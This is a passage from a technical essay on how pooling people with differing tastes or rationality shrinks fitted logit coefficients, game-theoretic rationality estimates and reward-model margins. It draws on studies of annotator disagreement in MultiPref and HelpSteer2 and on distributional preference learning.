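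This changes the figure that economists want from such data, the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for a lower risk of death. It is about $984,000 in the standard logit and averages $609,000 across travellers in the mixed logit. The coefficient on noise also changes sign, from −0.03 to +0.14, which a common scaling factor can't explain. So the stability of a ratio should be checked in each dataset, and is least likely for attributes that people value very differently.

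### Why predictions for the population survive

Coefficients can shrink a good deal without harming predictions for the population. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, showed this with simulated people who answer yes when

X1 + X2 + ε > 0.

X1 and X2 are unrelated, and each has a variance of 3.29, the same as the logistic error ε. Cramer drew 100 samples of 3,000 people and fitted a logit to each, first with both variables and then without X2. Leaving out X2 lowered the average coefficient of X1 from 1.000 to 0.664. This is slightly below the 0.7 expected from the variance argument, because leaving out X2 also changes the shape of the error distribution. But the average effect of X1 on the probability of a yes was 0.129 in both fits.

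The slope of the logistic curve explains this. The probability P of a yes rises with X1 at a rate equal to X1's coefficient times P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only 0.09 when P is 0.9. Without X2 the model has less information, so its predicted probabilities cluster closer to 0.5, where P(1 − P) is largest. In one of Cramer's samples, their standard deviation fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The larger values of P(1 − P) almost exactly offset the smaller coefficient. Jeffrey Wooldridge had already proved that the two changes offset each other exactly in a probit model with a normally distributed omitted variable.

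Cramer also tried an X2 that splits people into two equal camps, one inclined towards yes and the other towards no. This produced the largest shrinkage of all his cases, to 0.606, but the average effect was 0.121 both with and without X2. In all of these simulations, X2 adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever X1 is, and everyone gives X1 the same weight. The result therefore doesn't cover disagreement about X1, the attribute whose effect the researcher wants to know.

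When a logit model has a separate constant for each option, maximizing the likelihood makes the predicted shares match the observed ones. The pooled model therefore reproduces the overall share of every option in its own data, however much people disagree. The same accuracy is not guaranteed for new options. Brownstone and Train note that, among households with the same observed characteristics, a standard logit predicts that a new small electric car will draw the same proportion of buyers from large luxury cars as from small ones.

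The same fits describe individuals poorly. In Cramer's sample, the log-likelihood fell from −1,199 to −1,748 when he left out X2. Spread over 3,000 choices, that is a drop from 67% to 56% in the typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Mood's *Logistic Regression* uses an artificial example to show how a curve for a population can differ from one for an individual. Girls are more likely than boys to go to university, but IQ has the same distribution in both sexes. Adding sex to the model still raises the coefficient of IQ from 0.80 to 0.99. If we plot the chance of going to university against IQ, each sex has its own steep S-shaped curve, with the boys' curve to the right of the girls'. Averaging the two gives a flatter curve. It correctly predicts the share of students at each IQ who will go to university, but its coefficient is too small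 for any individual boy or girl. Mood doesn't call either kind of curve wrong, because the flatter one describes the population and the steeper ones come closer to describing individuals.

Knowing how tastes vary in the population isn't enough to predict one person's choices. *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (1999) uses data from customers who each chose among four electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times. Revelt and Train held back each customer's last choice, estimated the distribution of tastes from the other choices, and then used Bayes' rule to work out where in that distribution each customer probably lay. Predictions of the last choice were far more accurate with this step than with the population distribution alone. In a simulation with known tastes, the average error in a taste coefficient fell from 0.8 to 0.72 with one choice per customer, and to about 0.45 with ten.

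### Comparing one group with another

Shrinkage can mislead a researcher who fits the same model to two groups and compares the coefficients. A logit coefficient estimates α/σ, where α is the attribute's effect on the underlying utility or propensity and σ measures the spread of what the model leaves unexplained. Two groups with the same α will have different coefficients if their σ differs.

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) illustrates this with the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, a statistically significant difference. This may reflect men getting more credit for the same work, but it could also come from a larger σ for women. The women's coefficients for all the other variables were smaller too, at between 25% and 86% of the men's, which is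 what a larger σ would produce. Women's careers at the time were also more varied, which is an independent reason to expect a larger σ.

Allison then fitted a model in which every variable had the same underlying effect for both sexes and only σ could differ. The estimated σ was about 35% larger for women than for men. Giving each sex its own set of coefficients didn't improve the fit significantly (p = 0.13). The data are compatible with men and women getting equal credit for articles but don't establish it, and Allison warns against drawing any substantive conclusion from the example.

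Allison's method works only if at least one variable has the same underlying effect in both groups, because choices identify the ratio α/σ, not α and σ separately. Mood describes an objection by the sociologist Richard Williams that a group that really does respond less to several variables can appear to have a larger σ. In *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Williams (2009) argues that researchers shouldn't use Allison's original method routinely.

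Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, is more hopeful. He proves that the ratio of the two σs can be estimated if at least one variable is known to have the same coefficient in both groups, though he calls the situation "certainly hopeless" with only one explanatory variable. He proposes using significance tests to find a variable whose coefficient doesn't differ. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so his approach still depends on an assumption about which effects are equal.

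Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, think that sociologists mostly worry needlessly about the unknown σ. Someone who wants to know how a treatment changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome can compare those odds between groups directly. The unknown σ is a problem only if the real target is a continuous quantity behind the outcome. One of their examples is the difference in utility between two products, which is what a reward margin is. Kuha and Mills's reassurance therefore doesn't apply to reward learning, which uses people's choices as evidence about that difference.

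Suppose that nurses and patients compare pairs of medical answers. In each pair, only one answer contains a factual correction, and one of the two, chosen at random, is blunter. Everyone values the correction at 1. The nurses are indifferent to bluntness, while half of the patients value it at +2 and the other half at −2.

The nurses pick the corrected answer 73.1% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 1. A patient picks it 95.3% of the time if its tone suits them (a margin of 3) and 26.9% of the time if it doesn't (a margin of −1). These average to 61.1%, which gives a coefficient of 0.45, and the fitted coefficient for bluntness is zero. Each patient values the correction exactly as much as a nurse does and has strong views about tone, but the fit makes the patients seem to care less than half as much about accuracy as the nurses do, and not at all about tone. If the answers in every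 pair were equally blunt, both groups would choose the corrected one 73.1% of the time.

Mood recommends average effects on probabilities for comparisons between groups, because omitted variables hardly affect them. In one of her examples, leaving out a variable lowered a coefficient from 1.005 to 0.626 but moved the average effect only from 0.142 to 0.143. Average effects wouldn't fix the comparison between nurses and patients, though. In these pairs, where one answer is always blunter than the other, adding the correction to an answer raises its average chance of winning from 50% to 73% among nurses and to 61% among patients. Both figures correctly measure how strongly each group's labels respond to accuracy, but not how much its members care about it.

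An engineer might fit a separate reward model to each group and average the two to give the groups an equal say. Suppose the example involves a longer explanation instead of the correction, and every patient values it at +1 and every nurse at −0.6. The true average is +0.2 in favour of the longer answer. But the patients disagree with each other about bluntness, which shrinks their fitted value for length to +0.45, while the nurses' stays at −0.6. The fitted values average −0.07, so the system would learn to give shorter answers, against the patients' preference.

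## Why does a mixed group look less rational than its members?

In game experiments, known payoffs fix the scale of the reward if players want only money, which removes part of the ambiguity between weak preferences and noisy choices. A single rationality coefficient λ fitted to a whole group still tends to be too low. How low it can go depends on whether the players differ in how carefully they choose or in what they want.

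### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the payoff from an action depends on what the other players do. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses by a noisy rule, such as the logit formula, based on the expected payoffs that result from everyone else's noisy choices. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, illustrate this with experiments that Ochs published in 1995. Two players each pick one of two actions. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they don't. Ochs raised the first player's prize for one of the two matches from 1 to 4 and then to 9. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player should still choose each action half the time, since any other mix would give the second player a reason to favour one action. In the experiment, first players chose the action with the bigger prize more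 often as the prize grew. Quantal response equilibrium predicts this because noisy players respond to the size of their own expected payoffs.

The basic model gives every player the same λ. Later models let λ vary. *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) does this for games in which players move in turn and are unsure how skilled their opponents are.

### Golman's theorem

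For players who differ only in λ, Golman proves that the pooled value is too low. Suppose that there are two actions and the better one pays Δ more. Player i chooses it with probability σ(λᵢΔ), and the pooled λ is the one that reproduces the average of these probabilities:

σ(λΔ) = average of σ(λᵢΔ).

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. A concave function is one whose slope keeps falling, and σ is concave for positive numbers. Since every λᵢΔ is positive,

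average of σ(λᵢΔ) ≤ σ(λ̄Δ),

where λ̄ is the average of the individual values. Therefore σ(λΔ) ≤ σ(λ̄Δ). Because σ is increasing, λΔ ≤ λ̄Δ, and dividing by Δ gives λ ≤ λ̄. The two are equal only if everyone has the same λ. This is the attenuation of reward margins again, with the variation now in people's rationality instead of their tastes. The logistic curve isn't essential, since the proof works for any choice rule whose random errors have a single-peaked distribution.

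The size of the bias depends on the payoff gap. Suppose half the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 3, so the average λ is 2.

| Payoff gap Δ | Share of choices that are mistakes | Pooled λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 15.8% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 1.07 |

When the gap is small, all the players are on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve around zero, so averaging them causes almost no bias. When the gap is large, the less rational players make nearly all the mistakes. At a gap of 10, they err about once in 22,000 choices and the others about once in ten trillion. The group's error rate is then half that of its less rational members, and halving such a small rate takes only a slight increase in λ, from 1 to 1.07. Golman proves that the pooled λ approaches the lowest individual value as the gap grows.

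An experimenter could therefore estimate the average λ by using very small payoff gaps, but in this example a standard error of 0.2 needs about 10,000 independent choices at a gap of 0.1, compared with fewer than 200 at a gap of 1.

### The No Conflict game

Golman applies the theorem to an experiment that Guyer and Rapoport published in 1972, in which 214 people played a game called No Conflict. If both players choose A, each gets 4 points, and if both choose B, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 3. A player therefore gets one point more by choosing A than by choosing B, whatever the other player does.

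The players chose A 90% of the time. With Δ = 1, the pooled λ is the log-odds of 0.9, or ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The players would produce the same 90% if half of them had λ = 1.52 and chose A 82% of the time, while the other half had λ = 3.85 and chose it 98% of the time. The average λ would then be 2.68, so the pooled value would be 18% too low.

Many other combinations fit as well. If half of the players never made mistakes, the other half would have to choose B 20% of the time. That gives the less rational half a λ of ln 4, or 1.39, the lowest value possible with two groups of equal size. If the groups can differ in size, λ can be even lower. A fifth of the players could choose at random, with a λ of 0, while everyone else always chose A, and the total would again be 90%. Golman stresses that there is no reason to think the players really formed two groups.

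### Games with more than two actions

With three or more actions, a single λ generally can't match every choice probability, so the analyst uses the value that fits best. Golman simulated 8,013 such cases with various payoffs and values of λ. The fitted λ was below the true average in 7,467 of them, or 93%, and across all of them it was 85% of the true average.

The 546 exceptions come from the feedback between players. The pooled model gets the group's choices slightly wrong, so its estimate of what each action earns against that group is also slightly wrong. Occasionally this second error raises the fitted λ by more than the first effect lowers it. In further simulations with fixed payoffs, Golman found no exceptions. These simulations are the closer parallel to reward learning, because an annotator who compares two answers has no opponent whose choices change what the answers are worth.

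Estimates from real players show a bias of similar size. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had 74 students play 17 games once each. When they fitted a single λ to all the games together, it was 0.10. When they let λ vary evenly across players between zero and an upper limit, its mean was 0.12. The single λ is about 83% of that mean, although both figures are rounded.

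The statistical evidence that players differ in λ is mixed, however. Across all the games, Rogers and colleagues reject a single λ at p < 0.001, but letting λ vary improves the log-likelihood only from −1,192 to −1,183. They can't reject a single λ in any individual game. This is unsurprising because they fitted their models to the number of players who chose each action, and a mixture of careful and careless players produces nearly the same numbers as one intermediate λ. In a betting game that the same students played 25 times, the best estimate of the spread in λ was zero.

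### Why a pooled λ does not carry over to other games

The pooled λ depends on the payoff gap as well as on the players, so an estimate from one game can be badly wrong in another, even if nobody's rationality changes. Golman constructs an extreme case from No Conflict. Suppose half the players have a λ of about 461 and the other half about 1.39. Together they choose A 90% of the time, and the pooled λ is 2.20 as before. Now divide all the payoffs by 100. The first half still choose A 99% of the time, but the second half now choose almost at random, so A's overall share is 75%. The pooled λ is now about 108. The earlier estimate of 2.20 would have predicted a share of only 50.5%.

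The analyst can still safely predict from the first game that at least 10% of players will choose B in the scaled-down game, because smaller payoff gaps make mistakes more likely for every player. The estimate of λ adds nothing reliable to that prediction.

A mixed group also doesn't behave like any single logit player. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman, 2011) proves that, except in rare cases, an imaginary player who matched the group in every game would have errors that aren't independent across actions. For example, suppose half of a group chooses at random and half never makes mistakes. Between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0, the group picks the better one 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. If a third action that pays 2 is added, the players who never make mistakes all switch to it, and only the random ones still choose the first two,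 at odds of 1 to 1. Under the logit formula, the odds between the first two actions would have stayed at 3 to 1.

Rogers and colleagues found that the best single λ ranged from 0.03 to 0.98 in fifteen of their games and was infinite in the other two, meaning that the Nash equilibrium fitted best. They caution that these values are hard to compare because the spread of payoffs also differed between games. Some of the variation may also reflect parts of people's reasoning that quantal response equilibrium leaves out.

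Pooling can even lead researchers to prefer the wrong theory. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) compares two accounts of how people learn in a repeated game. In reinforcement learning, as economists use the term, players repeat actions that have earned them high payoffs. In belief learning, they predict what their opponents will do from past behaviour and choose accordingly. Wilcox shows that when players have different parameters, a pooled fit can be severely biased in favour of reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a player's past choices carry information about that player's parameters, so a model that predicts from those choices can fit lasting differences between people as if they were learning. Letting the parameters vary across players greatly reduces the bias, even if the analyst assumes the wrong distribution for them.

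### Players who want different things

The players in Golman's theorem agree about which action is better, and each chooses it more than half the time, so the pooled λ is never lower than the least rational player's. When people have different goals, the pooled λ can be lower than everyone's.

Players who prefer the action with the lower payoff choose the higher-paying one with probability σ(−λᵢΔ), as if their λ were negative. When everyone's choices are pooled, theirs partly cancel those of the other players, as in the earlier 70/30 example, where the pooled margin was less than a third of each person's. Golman's proof doesn't cover a group that includes such players, because the logistic curve is convex below zero.

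The game No Conflict could hide this kind of disagreement. A player who cares only about finishing ahead of the opponent should choose B. If the opponent chooses A, B gives a one-point lead and A gives a tie. If the opponent chooses B, B gives a tie and A leaves the player one point behind. So B is better by exactly one point for this player, and A is better by the same margin for a player who wants the most points.

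Suppose everyone has λ = 4, and 8.5% of the players want to finish ahead while the rest want points. Each person then acts on their goal 98% of the time, and A's overall share is 90%. An analyst who assumes everyone wants points will again estimate λ at 2.20, a little over half of each player's true value. The estimate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 10% of the players wanted to finish ahead. So we can't tell from Guyer and Rapoport's 90% whether the people who chose B were careless or competitive.

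### Risk aversion

If a model is wrong about players' goals, their choices can look completely random. Goeree and colleagues designed a matching pennies game in which each player chose between a safe action, which paid 200 or 160, and a risky one, which paid 370 or 10. They prove that if players care only about their average payoff, one of the two players must choose the risky action at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium, however noisy the choices are. In the experiment, players in that role chose it only 35% of the time. A model that assumes players care only about their average payoff fits these results best at λ = 0, which means that players choose at random.

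Goeree and colleagues then allowed for risk aversion by replacing each payoff x with the utility x^(1−r), where a larger r means a stronger dislike of risk. They estimated r at 0.44, which makes an even chance of 370 or 10 worth about as much as a certain 134, less than either safe payoff. With utility scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the error parameter 1/λ was 0.150. This means λ was about 6.7, so players were responding to payoffs after all. The same people had also chosen between lotteries, and those choices gave an r of 0.31. Predictions based on the lottery choices came close to the average behaviour in the game, which makes it less likely that risk aversion is just a convenient extra parameter.

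For Ochs's games, the estimated error parameter falls from 0.66 to 0.010 when the model includes risk aversion. But the model with risk aversion also rescales the payoffs, so the fall doesn't measure how much more rational the players look.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) ran a further set of matching pennies games, whose results support two explanations. According to Golman, they found evidence that λ differs between players. Goeree and colleagues fitted the same data with one λ and one level of risk aversion, r, for all players. They estimated r at 0.43, almost the same as in the other two sets of games. Both explanations could be partly right, because people can differ in λ and also dislike risk.

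A second study, *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), found that explaining why people bid too much in laboratory auctions required both noise and risk aversion.

In these fits, everyone shares the same risk aversion, so the low λ comes from a wrong assumption about the group's common goal, not from disagreement. But people's attitudes to risk surely differ too, and Goeree and colleagues note that such differences would have effects similar to noise in their model.

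### Altruism

Altruism is a better test of disagreement because one experiment estimated it separately for each person. Goeree et al. (2002) gave 32 people ten decisions about how many of 25 tokens to contribute to a group of two or four. A token was worth 5 cents to a player who kept it. A contributed token paid 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each of the other members. Players who want only money and never make mistakes would contribute nothing.

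The design can separate mistakes from generosity. Contributing by mistake costs less when the contributor gets back 4 cents instead of 2, and people did contribute more in that case. But contributions also tended to rise with the amount that others received and with the size of the group. Neither affects what a contribution costs the giver, so noise alone can't explain the pattern.

The models in the study add a player's own earnings to the other players' earnings, which are weighted by an altruism parameter. An alternative motive is warm glow, a fixed pleasure from each token given, regardless of how much it benefits others. The error parameter is in cents, and a larger value means noisier choices.

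| Motives in the model | Error parameter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Warm glow, same for everyone | 26 | 6 |
| Altruism and warm glow, same for everyone | 22 | 5 |
| Altruism, same for everyone | 19 | 3 |
| Altruism, normally distributed across people | 17 | 3 |
| Altruism, estimated for each person | 17 | 3 |

People differed widely in altruism. The individual estimates, which leave out three people who never contributed anything, ran from −0.5 to 0.45. A negative estimate means that the person would pay to reduce others' earnings, but only one of these was statistically significant. Allowing for these differences in altruism lowered the error parameter from 19 to 17, which raises λ by about 12%. The change is in the expected direction but smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so this experiment is only weak evidence that disagreement had inflated the apparent noise.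 The larger fall, from 26 to 19, comes from replacing warm glow with a motive that fits the data better, and both of those models assume that everyone is alike.

In an earlier experiment, Palfrey and Prisbrey also found both noise and differences in motive. Their paper, *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996), attributes the excess contributions in their games to random variation in behaviour and a few altruistic players.

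The way a model represents mistakes also affects how much of the variation an analyst attributes to motives. In *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games*, Breitmoser (2012) compared several models of choice on data from public goods games and from dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Models that put the randomness in people's behaviour or in their tastes didn't identify social motives reliably, while a random utility model captured the choices well. Estimates of how altruistic or careless players are can therefore change with the error model, even when the experimenter has set every payoff.

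## Does the effect appear when annotators label language model answers?

Annotators who compare a language model's answers don't choose between known payoffs, so their rewards lack the fixed scale that money provides in a game experiment. The same opinions can also produce a small or large margin, depending on what engineers do with the labels before fitting.

### One label, all labels or a vote

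*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings and preferences, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator picks the second. A language model turns each prompt-answer pair into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. Logistic regression on the difference between the two lists then gives the weights, although in practice engineers usually adjust the rest of the network too.

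Many datasets have one label per pair of answers. When several people label the same pair, an engineer can train on every label or first reduce them to a majority vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverging Preferences* that earlier public datasets either used a single annotator or published only a merged label, which made disagreement impossible to study.

In the earlier group, 70% of people have a margin of +2 and 30% have a margin of −2. Suppose five of them, drawn at random, label each of many similar pairs.

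| Training labels | Share favouring A | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| All five labels | 65.2% | 0.63 |
| Majority vote of five | 76.8% | 1.20 |
| Only pairs on which all five agree | 95.9% | 3.15 |

Keeping all five labels only makes the estimate of 0.63 more precise, while a vote of five inflates the margin even more than the earlier vote of three. Dropping every pair with a dissenting label leaves 12% of the pairs and gives a margin larger than that of anyone in the group. Although the people are the same in every row, someone who looked for small margins as a sign of disagreement would find them only in the first two rows, not the last two.

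A vote also increases large margins by a larger factor than small ones. A vote of five turns a margin of 1.5 into 3.05 and a margin of 3 into 6.91. If A leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 1.5, then A leads C by 3 before the vote. After it, A leads C by 6.91, although the two smaller margins add up to only 6.10. No single reward can fit the votes perfectly, even though one could have fitted the original labels.

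### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four annotators compared each pair and marked their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators gave each answer its own score from 1 to 5. To turn these scores into preferences, Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They also put back the samples with high disagreement, which the main version of HelpSteer2 leaves out. Leaving them out is a milder form of the filter in the last row of the table.

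A pair counts as contested here if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. Contested pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed the causes. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a pair.

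| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Annotators also disagreed about refusals. In MultiPref, a fifth of the contested pairs consisted of two refusals that were worded differently, for example one that corrected the user's assumptions and one that only apologised.

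Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes, and that over 75% of it involves factors such as length, complexity or how annotators read an unclear request. But they inferred these causes from the texts, without asking the annotators for their reasons or having them label the same pair again. If two answers differ greatly in length, annotators may have disagreed because they prefer different lengths, or some may have picked almost at random.

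### Do contested pairs get smaller margins?

If the earlier derivation is right about pooling, training on all labels should give smaller margins than training on votes, and contested pairs should have smaller margins than agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models both ways, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they recorded the probability the reward model gave to the answer it scored higher. The averages are below.

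| Test pairs | MultiPref, votes | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, votes | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Contested, significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

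The first prediction holds in every row. For contested pairs in MultiPref, the average probability corresponds to a margin of about 1.37 after training on votes and 0.68 after training on all labels. That is close to the halving in the 70/30 example.

The results give the second prediction little support. Margins in MultiPref roughly halve for the agreed pairs as well, from about 1.30 to 0.70, and with all labels the contested pairs are only 0.6 percentage points below them. HelpSteer2 fits the prediction better, because with all labels its contested pairs have a margin of about 0.74, a fifth lower than the 0.93 of its agreed pairs. In both datasets, though, the pairs with significant preferences on both sides have larger margins than contested pairs in general. The groups contain between 69 and 298 pairs, and the results table has no standard errors, so the smaller differences may be chance.

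Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small margin can identify a contested pair. With models trained on all labels, a randomly drawn contested pair had a smaller margin than a randomly drawn agreed pair 44% of the time in MultiPref and 49% in HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

The derivation concerns a model that has access to how people split on each pair, so these results count against it less than they seem to. A real reward model has to predict that split from the text of pairs it has never seen, and these models did not do this well. The MultiPref model trained on all labels matched an individual annotator's preference 64.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 64.7%. It had learned roughly how often its predictions would be right, but not which pairs would divide people. The model trained on votes was right 66.3% of the time, with an average confidence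 of 76.2%. That is overconfident for predicting one person's label, but the model was trained to predict votes.

The sorting into agreed and contested pairs is also rough, because each pair has only four labels. If everyone has a margin of +2, there is a 40% chance that at least one of four annotators will dissent. A pair that splits the population 70/30 with margins of ±2 has a 20% chance of four matching labels. Some "contested" pairs are therefore just noisy, and some "agreed" pairs would divide a larger group. The definition of a contested pair also excludes disagreements in which everybody's preference was slight. The agreed pairs were not filtered this way, which tends to bias the comparison towards larger margins among the contested pairs.

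Overfitting is another difficulty. When a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whether or not other people would have disagreed. A reward model that can memorise its training data will keep increasing the margin without limit. With the 4,096 numbers in the LLaMA example, a weighted sum can generally reproduce any labels on 4,096 pairs. Opposed labels on the same pair prevent this unlimited growth. If five labels split three to two, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of log 1.5, or about 0.41, however long training continues.

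When each pair has a single label, margins shrink only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike, so that one person's label for A offsets another's for B on a different prompt. Stopping training early also keeps margins small. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the data, checked the model every quarter of a pass, and kept the best version. Part of the gap between votes and all labels may therefore come from how far the margins grew before training stopped, and not from people's opinions.

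HelpSteer2's annotators gave scores, so the effect can be checked without the logistic curve. Zhang and colleagues trained a second kind of model to predict these scores by least squares. When trained on all labels, it scored the two answers an average of 0.68 points apart in agreed pairs and 0.57 in contested ones. Averaging scores makes opposed opinions cancel but causes no attenuation, so this is modest evidence, and only of cancellation.

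A language model that replaces the annotators as judge doesn't reproduce their disagreement. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that people disagreed about and 73.1% of those they agreed on. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. When people disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied with the request and the other refused, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

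### The order that a pooled fit produces

Training a language model moves it towards the answers with the highest reward, so an engineer also needs to know how a reward model fitted to all annotators ranks answers when they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that its ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is compared equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

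The result comes from the slope of the loss, which for each pair is the fitted probability of a choice minus its observed share. An option a appears in a comparison with every rival b, so the best fit requires these slopes to sum to zero:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b), summed over all rivals b.

The right-hand side is a's Borda count, apart from a constant. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a were also compared with itself, makes the left-hand side the same increasing function of reward for every option, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

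This explains the reversal in the earlier example, where answer A was blunt and answer B contained a factual correction. A beats C 64.8% of the time and beats B 51.5% of the time, an average of 58%. B beats C 71.1% of the time and beats A 48.5% of the time, an average of 60%, so B comes first. Without answer C, the fit would put A first. The order of two answers can depend on which other answers the engineer includes.

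Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count can give strong feelings less weight than a mean of utilities would. An option's Borda count is its average percentile across people's rankings. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile is an S-shaped function of utility, which flattens at very high and very low utilities.

In a simulated test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 was worth a to everybody. An option above 0.8 was worth 2a to half of the people and nothing to the other half, so its mean utility was still a. The option at 1 therefore had the highest mean utility. The Borda count instead ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. The option at 1 wins only 55%, the same as the option at 0.45, while one just below 0.8 wins about 90%. The reward that Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted to the comparisons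 followed the Borda count closely and departed from the mean.

Apart from some unusual cases, the two orders agree if and only if the options' deviations from their means are independent of one another and have the same distribution. Ordinary noise may come close to meeting this condition, but tastes rarely do because people disagree more about some options than others.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, as voting theorists have long known. In the example with three answers, suppose 6% of annotators want A to win and always claim to prefer C to B. B's share against C falls from 71.1% to about 67%, and the fit now ranks A first, even though the honest comparison of A with B hasn't changed.

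Each MultiPref comparison has only two answers, so a model that could score each prompt separately would follow the majority. The Borda count matters when a prompt has several answers, and probably also when the model applies what it learned from one prompt to another.

### Fitting a spread instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, answer a has a mean reward μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the probability that it beats answer b is

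Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)).

This resembles the formula for a pooled probit model with normally distributed tastes, except that the shrinkage can differ between answers. A blunt answer that divides people can have a high mean and a large spread, whereas an ordinary reward model would have to lower its score. The scale is still arbitrary, since doubling every μ and s leaves the result unchanged. The spread also mixes each person's noise with differences between people. A second version of the method replaces the normal curve with probabilities for a set of evenly spaced rewards.

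For a test with real labels, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which criterion applied to each comparison. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They also measured how often it gave the more helpful answer the higher score on harmless prompts.

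| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal spread, judged by its mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal spread, judged by its low end | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced rewards, judged by their mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
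| Evenly spaced rewards, judged by their low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low end is the first percentile of an answer's estimated rewards, so an answer scores badly if it does badly on either criterion. Compared with the standard model, scoring answers this way lowered the preference for harmful answers by about a fifth with the normal spread and by nearly half with evenly spaced rewards, while helpfulness fell by about two points. When answers were scored by their mean reward instead, the new models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks.

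The spread also showed that something was missing from the data. When the normal version was trained on the helpfulness labels, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variance in reward, compared with 77% for the harmlessness labels and only 53% for both sets together. But the conflict here came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different tastes, and an engineer could remove much of it by specifying in the reward model's input which instruction applied.

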